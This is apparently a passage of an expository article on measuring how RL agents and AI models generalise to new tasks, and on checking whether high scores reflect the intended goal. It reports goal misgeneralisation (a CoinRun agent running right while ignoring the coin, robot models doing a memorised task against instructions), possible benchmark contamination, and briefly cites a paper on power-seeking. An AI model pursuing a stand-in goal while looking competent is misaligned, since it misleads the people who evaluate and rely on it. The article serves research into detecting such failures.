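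The comparison of absolute scores is weaker. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the developers also plotted each group's curve relative to that group's best score. The main comparison normalised scores by those of a version of AdA trained further on these tasks, so the normaliser reflects what an agent can do with an agent's controls.

One exception was Spacer Tool, which people solved and AdA did not. Two objects have to come together but vanish if the player touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. The developers note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand, whereas people have used one object to push another since childhood. Another exception was a version of Small Workstation that AdA solved and people could not. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking any of them off. All the rules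 were visible, so the difficulty was probably in handling the objects.

AdA still failed at Spacer Tool after watching a human expert solve it in the first trial, and a version of AdA trained further on the hand-authored tasks also failed. Further training had been enough for XLand's agent on Make Follow Easy. One possible reason is that an agent wandering with a follower sometimes reaches the right floor by accident and can learn from the reward, while an agent that keeps touching the objects in Spacer Tool destroys them before it can earn any reward.

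Some of the hand-authored tasks also have a known limit on zero-shot success. In one, three spheres lie in different directions, only one of them produces the goal object, and the agent has time to reach just one. The best possible success rate on the first trial is therefore one in three.

### More trials than in training

AdA trained with at most six trials per task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also reports AdA's scores with eight and 13 trials, where the tasks are of a familiar kind but the episodes are up to about twice as long as any in training. AdA kept improving up to 13 trials but not beyond. With 13 trials, it did better than with one on over 80 per cent of the generated test tasks.

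The developers trained other versions to find out why. Allowing up to 24 trials in training greatly improved scores in later trials. Extending the memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps helped further, but only when combined with the longer training episodes. With both changes, the agent kept improving in episodes that lasted more than half an hour. The limit at 13 trials therefore came mainly from the training range.

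### Other ways to vary the distance from training

Researchers had long measured how generalisation depends on variety in training. For Procgen, introduced in 2019, OpenAI researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and plotted their scores on the full range of levels against the number of training levels. Agents trained on few levels scored much worse on new levels than on those they had trained on, and some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. This curve is still a useful diagnostic, but all the levels come from the same generator, so only the particular level is new to the agent.

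Avalon, a 3D survival environment from 2022, separates tasks by the skills they require. Of its 20 task types, 16 focus on basic skills such as climbing or throwing, and the other four require the agent to combine several of these skills, for example to find food across difficult terrain. An agent trained only on the 16 basic types must combine skills in new ways in the other four, while the physics, controls and reward stay the same. Like XLand's test, this tests recombination, but the parts being combined are whole skills, which are larger than XLand's.

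Kinetix, from 2024, has a test set closer to XLand's hand-authored one. Its generator assembles two-dimensional machines from random shapes, joints and motors, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The test levels are human-designed machines and obstacle courses. The agent solved some of them without further training, and fine-tuning it worked much better than training from scratch. The parts and the goal were familiar, but random assembly would rarely produce a working vehicle or a walking robot.

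### Worlds made by a different system

A more demanding test is to place the agent in a world that someone else built for another purpose. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes such tests of a Google DeepMind agent based on Gemini, a large language model that also processes images. The agent sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language and controls a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it in seven commercial video games and three research environments, then tested it in worlds it had not trained in.

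| Test world | New to the agent's game training | Already familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | visuals, menus and mechanics | gathering, building and fighting in other games | more than 10 points better than its predecessor, SIMA 1 |
| Minecraft | block-like visuals, recipes and menus | what Gemini had learned about Minecraft | success in 26 of 50 task categories, against 2 for SIMA 1 |
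| The Gunk, an adventure game | a suction tool and a linear story | navigation and on-screen hints | the first 15 to 20 minutes, with a person giving instructions |
| Worlds from Genie 3 | photorealistic scenes made by another AI system | navigation and the controls | reached places of interest, with no success rate |

For a rough human baseline, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 32 per cent of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of 16 Minecraft tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 26 of 50 categories, because the agent played each Minecraft task from 15 different starting points and a category may count after a single success. The SIMA Team also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people tended to run out of time while the agent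 tended to explore badly.

Genie 3 is the most interesting case for generality because neither SIMA 2's developers nor any game studio designed the scenes. It generates a world as a stream of images that respond to the player's inputs. Such a world is hard to use for scoring because, unlike XLand, it presumably keeps no record of where every object is. A person or another model therefore has to watch and judge whether the agent succeeded. The team mainly demonstrates that SIMA 2 can walk to a place it is told to find. This is evidence that navigation carries over to realistic scenery, but a few demonstrations can't show how often it does.

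The new environments were probably not entirely new to Gemini, which had probably encountered many photographs of streets and forests and a great deal of text about Minecraft in its earlier training. But without the game training, two versions of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments. SIMA 2's ability to act therefore came largely from the game training, while its understanding of what a campfire is or which tool cuts stone could have come from Gemini.

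### Games whose rules nobody explains

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, goes further and does not tell the agent its goal. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must discover both the rules and what counts as winning.

A studio made the games by hand and followed several of the principles above. To check that two games differed, the developers compared the programs that solve them. The games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. For separate programs of 300 and 500 lines, this means a joint program of 400 lines or fewer.

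The developers also measured how often random play succeeds, a baseline missing from XLand's published participation rates. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the opening levels. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the developers kept it only if at least two completed every level. "Solvable by humans" therefore means that some people can complete a game the first time they see it, even if most fail.

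The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing models through their providers' servers, and the other half are for a competition. The private games are harder and use different mechanics from the public ones, so that practice on the public games helps less.

The score of a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

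The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent for that level. The test stops an agent at five times the baseline, where completing the level would earn 4 per cent. Later levels count for more, and beating the human baseline earns only a small bonus. In a five-level game, an agent that completed only the first level, at human efficiency, would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent.

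Models have progressed rapidly since the benchmark's release:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (March) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | official, with notes that the model keeps |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | special adapter |

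The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. To score 100 per cent, a model must complete every level and be, on average, at least as efficient as the human baseline. With the right set-up, the best model has therefore caught up with people on a test where all leading models had scored below 1 per cent nine months earlier.

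Part of the rise comes from the software around the models, often called a harness, which passes them observations and stores their notes. In July, the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set-up that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the overall scores as 7.8 and 38.3 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold difference, but OpenAI reports a tripling, so the two figures may refer to different sets of games.

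An agent can fail in a new world because of the way it is connected to that world. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, but rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates why with an experiment on a harness that one research group built while it had access to only a few public games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another.

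The competition allows specialised systems, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. That score measures how well a system built for such games can do, not how well a general model handles a kind of game it wasn't prepared for. According to Faisal, all the winning solutions are open source, so others can examine how the teams prepared them.

### Why nobody can list what a language model has seen

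Outsiders don't have access to the text used to train a leading language model, and its developer may also have added practice tasks that other models generated. Even the developer can't easily search all this material for everything that resembles a test. Exact copies are easy to find, but it is harder to find a puzzle that uses the same idea with different pictures.

Such knowledge has appeared in a model's reasoning on the earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of coloured grids given to models as arrays of numbers. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the model's reasoning referred to the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the training data must have contained plenty of ARC material. It adds that a company could generate millions of similar tasks,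 train on those it can verify, and cover the space so densely that the benchmark would test little adaptation.

The jump to 30.2 per cent in July raised the same question about the new benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the private games.

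On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Two games are limited evidence, and better reasoning and genre-specific practice could both have contributed.

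An evaluator can narrow the question down without access to the training data. If a model improves equally on several private collections from different designers, practice on one format probably doesn't explain the improvement. Games written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, although their mechanics may have been. Researchers who need to know exactly what was new to an agent still have to train it themselves on a known set of tasks, as XLand's developers did, but the agent will then know much less about the world.

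## Checking whether a high score shows pursuit of the given goal

Even when a task is certainly new, a high score shows only that the agent's behaviour satisfied the goal. The agent may have been pursuing something else that coincided with it. Suppose every yellow sphere in a set of arenas lies on top of a hill. An agent that always climbs the nearest hill will score well on "be near the yellow sphere", even in arenas it has never seen, and evaluators won't notice the mistake until they test it with a sphere in a valley.

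Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that was merely correlated with the intended one in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. The agent may look as skilful as ever while receiving almost no reward, unlike an agent that fails in the ordinary way by getting stuck or acting aimlessly.

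### The CoinRun experiment

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin.

The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it bumped into it on the way. Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their own version of CoinRun, although the videos on their website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, are hand-picked.

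Held-out levels from the original generator could not have revealed this, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. An agent that is only trying to reach the end still reaches the coin, so testing it on more of these levels would not have exposed the problem.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time. In testing, they counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often when its position had varied more often in training. With random placement 2 per cent of the time, they did so about a third as often as with no random placement.

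A later version of the paper looks more closely at what the agent had learned. The network has one output that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's stand-in goal better than "reach the end of the level", though the two could not have been told apart on the original levels either.

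### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the problem in mathematical form. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the stand-in there can fall well short of the best possible score. On all other levels, pursuing the stand-in perfectly also earns the best possible score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of the total, an agent that follows the stand-in everywhere loses very little:

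loss in average score ≤ α

With α = 0.01, the agent could pursue the wrong goal on every level and still average within 0.01 of the optimum. The same limit applies to a held-out set from the same generator. A percentile curve hardly helps, because failures on 1 per cent of levels barely move the 10th percentile. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes, without assuming any particular environment, that if the training situations don't distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

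Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied α in three maze games. In two of them the agent had to find cheese, which usually lay in a corner in one game and on a dish in the other. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests brought reward. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents kept misgeneralising until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. The 2 per cent that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

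A different training method needed fewer levels with the cheese outside the corner. It trains more often on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is outside the corner, so those levels become more common in training. The most advanced version worked for every positive share of those levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. But that version computed the exact best score for each level, which is impossible in XLand. When the same method had to estimate the best score in the key game, it did worse than ordinary training.

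XLand's difficulty filter may even remove tasks that would reveal that an agent is pursuing a stand-in for the given goal. If the agent confidently pursues the stand-in and earns nothing, the filter can't distinguish the task from one that is too hard, and would tend to reject it.

### Which stand-in an agent learns

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, which suggests that colour mattered more to it than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this experiment (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*) and traced the preference to the colour channel the agents used to detect the object. The choice of channel was arbitrary, so a preference that looks meaningful may have a trivial cause.

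Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

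Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features the second target lacked. XLand's agents went through several stages too, since later generations began by imitating earlier ones. Old preferences could persist in them as well, although an agent that receives its goal as an input needs fixed preferences less.

### Why receiving the goal helps, and when it doesn't

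The CoinRun agent receives no description of its goal, so it has to infer from reward alone that the coin matters. XLand's agent receives its goal at every step, and its training pairs similar worlds with many different goals. On average, each of the 4,000 training worlds appeared in about 850 tasks. This variety breaks most accidental links between a place and a reward, so an agent that always climbed the nearest hill would do badly in most tasks.

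Other links remain because they hold in every world. An agent holding a yellow sphere is also near it, so an agent could treat "be near" as "hold" and usually lose nothing. The difference matters if the goal is to be near the sphere without holding it. Under the earlier assumptions about XLand's training games, only about 0.3 per cent of the goals that mention being near a given sphere would also require not holding it. Ordinary training succeeded in the mazes at higher shares than this, but the comparison is rough, because XLand's agent can read the condition "not hold" and has practised it in other goals.

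Research on robots shows that an agent given a goal may not use it. Vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, often learn to recognise a scene and do whatever people usually did in it. *LangForce* (2026) describes one such model that succeeded on 47.8 per cent of attempts across 24 tasks when it had instructions, and on 44.6 per cent when its developers trained and tested it without them.

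*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 97.1 per cent of attempts with instructions and 69.1 per cent without. But in the part of LIBERO where all tasks share one scene and only the instruction differs, it succeeded on only 10 per cent without instructions. This supports XLand's approach of training many goals in the same worlds, because the agent then can't tell from the scene what to do.

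### Changing the goal in mid-episode

Stooke and colleagues tested directly whether their agent follows its current goal. They took 500 single-predicate tasks from the test set, used co-players that never moved, and extended each episode from 900 to 1,350 steps. They gave the agent one goal for the first 450 steps, then replaced it with another and scored the remaining 900. For comparison, they also ran the agent with its memory reset at the switch, as if it were just starting with the new goal. The two scores were almost the same, although the goal had never changed within an episode during training.

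Three imaginary agents, with invented scores, show how to interpret this:

| Agent | Score with memory reset | Score with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its current goal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sticks with its first goal | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ignores its goal and follows a fixed routine | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The result rules out an agent that sticks with its first goal. It also shows that memories of the first goal don't confuse the agent much. But equal scores alone don't rule out an agent that ignores its goal, since changing the goal wouldn't affect its behavior. The level of the scores counts against that possibility. Stooke and colleagues plotted the score of random actions for comparison, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal would have been a better baseline. Continuing to score the agent on the first goal after the switch would also help, since that score should fall if the agent followed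 the change.

The test does not cover harder cases. The agent had probably practised most of these simple goals many times, and it had no reason to guess at another player's intentions because its co-player was motionless. The test also does not show whether the agent would notice a small change to a long goal, such as one new "not" among nine predicates.

One recorded episode suggests that the agent can at least weigh several options. These included putting a black pyramid on the orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The network's estimates of future reward suggest that the agent first planned to use the floor. After about two and a half seconds, it saw the sphere, the estimate for that option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. But the researchers chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the agent switches sensibly.

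### Habits that suit many goals

Some of the agent's behaviour depends only loosely on its goal. Stooke and colleagues report that it seeks out the other player to see what that player is doing, whatever its own goal is. It also tags a player who is holding an object mentioned in the agent's goal, whatever that player intends. This often helps, because the other player may be about to carry the object away, but it is a mistake if that player is bringing the object to the right place.

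Habits like these can raise scores across thousands of games, but the scores don't show whether the agent would drop a habit when it works against its goal. One could test this with an opponent that picks up the yellow sphere and keeps it. In half the episodes, the agent's goal is that the opponent is not holding the sphere, so tagging helps. In the other half, the goal is that the opponent is holding it, so the agent should leave the opponent alone. If the agent tags in both halves, it is following the habit rather than the goal. This test is especially useful because the difficulty filter probably removed most training tasks with the second kind of goal.

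The researchers also designed a game in which the agent could put either of two spheres on a floor, while the other player wanted one of the spheres elsewhere. As training went on, the agent increasingly chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, although this didn't necessarily bring it more reward on average. Most people would welcome this habit, but neither the goal nor the score seems to explain it.

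### One world, several conflicting goals

The clearest check is to keep everything the same except the instruction:

1. Choose a world and several goals that cannot hold at the same time. Confirm that each is achievable, for example by having a person try it.
2. Run the agent many times under each goal, with the same starting positions and co-players.
3. At every step, record which of the goals hold, including those the agent did not receive.
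4. Swap the objects' positions and repeat, to separate each object from its place.

Suppose five objects stand far apart in one arena, and the agent's goal is to be near one of them. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent is near each object, with invented numbers:

| Instruction: be near the | Yellow sphere | Purple sphere | Black sphere | Purple cube | Yellow cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
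| yellow sphere | **90** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| purple sphere | 1 | **88** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| black sphere | 0 | 1 | **91** | 1 | 1 |
| purple cube | 1 | 3 | 1 | **87** | 1 |
| yellow cube | 84 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **4** |

An ordinary evaluation would report the bold scores, which have an average of 72 per cent and a median of 88 per cent. The agent participates in all five tasks, because it occasionally passes the yellow cube. But when instructed to go to the yellow cube, it goes to the yellow sphere instead. In a large test set, this instruction might make up one task in fifty, and the fault would barely affect the average.

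The table also shows how much difference each instruction makes. For each goal, one can subtract its average under the other instructions from its score under its own:

effect of an instruction = score when instructed − average score when not instructed

The effect is 88 − 1.5 = 86.5 points for the purple sphere and 4 − 1 = 3 points for the yellow cube. The subtraction also removes free rewards, because a goal that holds equally often under every instruction has an effect of zero.

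This check takes little compute. Running five instructions for 100 episodes each takes 450,000 steps, less than half a per cent of the steps that XLand's researchers used to retrain their agent on a single task. The simulator already tracks which predicates are true, so recording extra goals adds almost no computation.

Fang and colleagues built a version of this test for robots. They gave models new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes, and recorded how often the models completed the new task and how often they completed the one they had learned for that scene:

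| Model | Success on the standard test | New task, as instructed | Old task, against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks were long or involved unfamiliar objects, so difficulty explains part of the low success, but not why the models so often completed the old task. On one group of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required, and average success on the new instructions rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The models could do more of these tasks than their first results suggested.

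An average can also make systematic behaviour look like guesswork. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with new combinations of positions and colours. The model GR00T-N1.6 followed instructions about position 100 per cent of the time and those about colour 5 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, it would average 52.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But it had learned to move down whenever it read "red", whatever was there.

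*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore chests. The robot results partly answer this objection, because the robot models are far from simple and still do the wrong task. But the paper's argument is mainly about whether such errors could lead an AI system to pursue catastrophic goals, and a robot picking up the wrong object is weak evidence that they could.

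### Looking inside the agent

Measurements of a network's internal activity can supplement these tests. Stooke and colleagues recorded their agent's activity over 30,000 episodes and could tell from it, with at least 80 per cent accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. The agent never receives its reward, so it must be comparing what it sees with its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the internal activity of a language model navigating a grid contained partial information about the positions of the walls, goal and agent.

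Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the same corner, the tree clearly showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. A network like XLand's is too complex to read this way.

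Finding the right information inside a network doesn't show that the agent acts on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects that robot models had learned to pick up. In one of these models, π0.5, the parts of the network that process the object's name still directed attention to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked, in turn, two routes by which the instruction can influence the robot's movements. With neither blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. With the route through the image blocked, it never did. With the direct route from instruction to movement blocked, it did so 64 times. The model was using the image, but the direct route was steering the arm towards the object's old position. When the objects were in their usual places, the arm reached the right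 one in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked, because both routes directed it to the same place.
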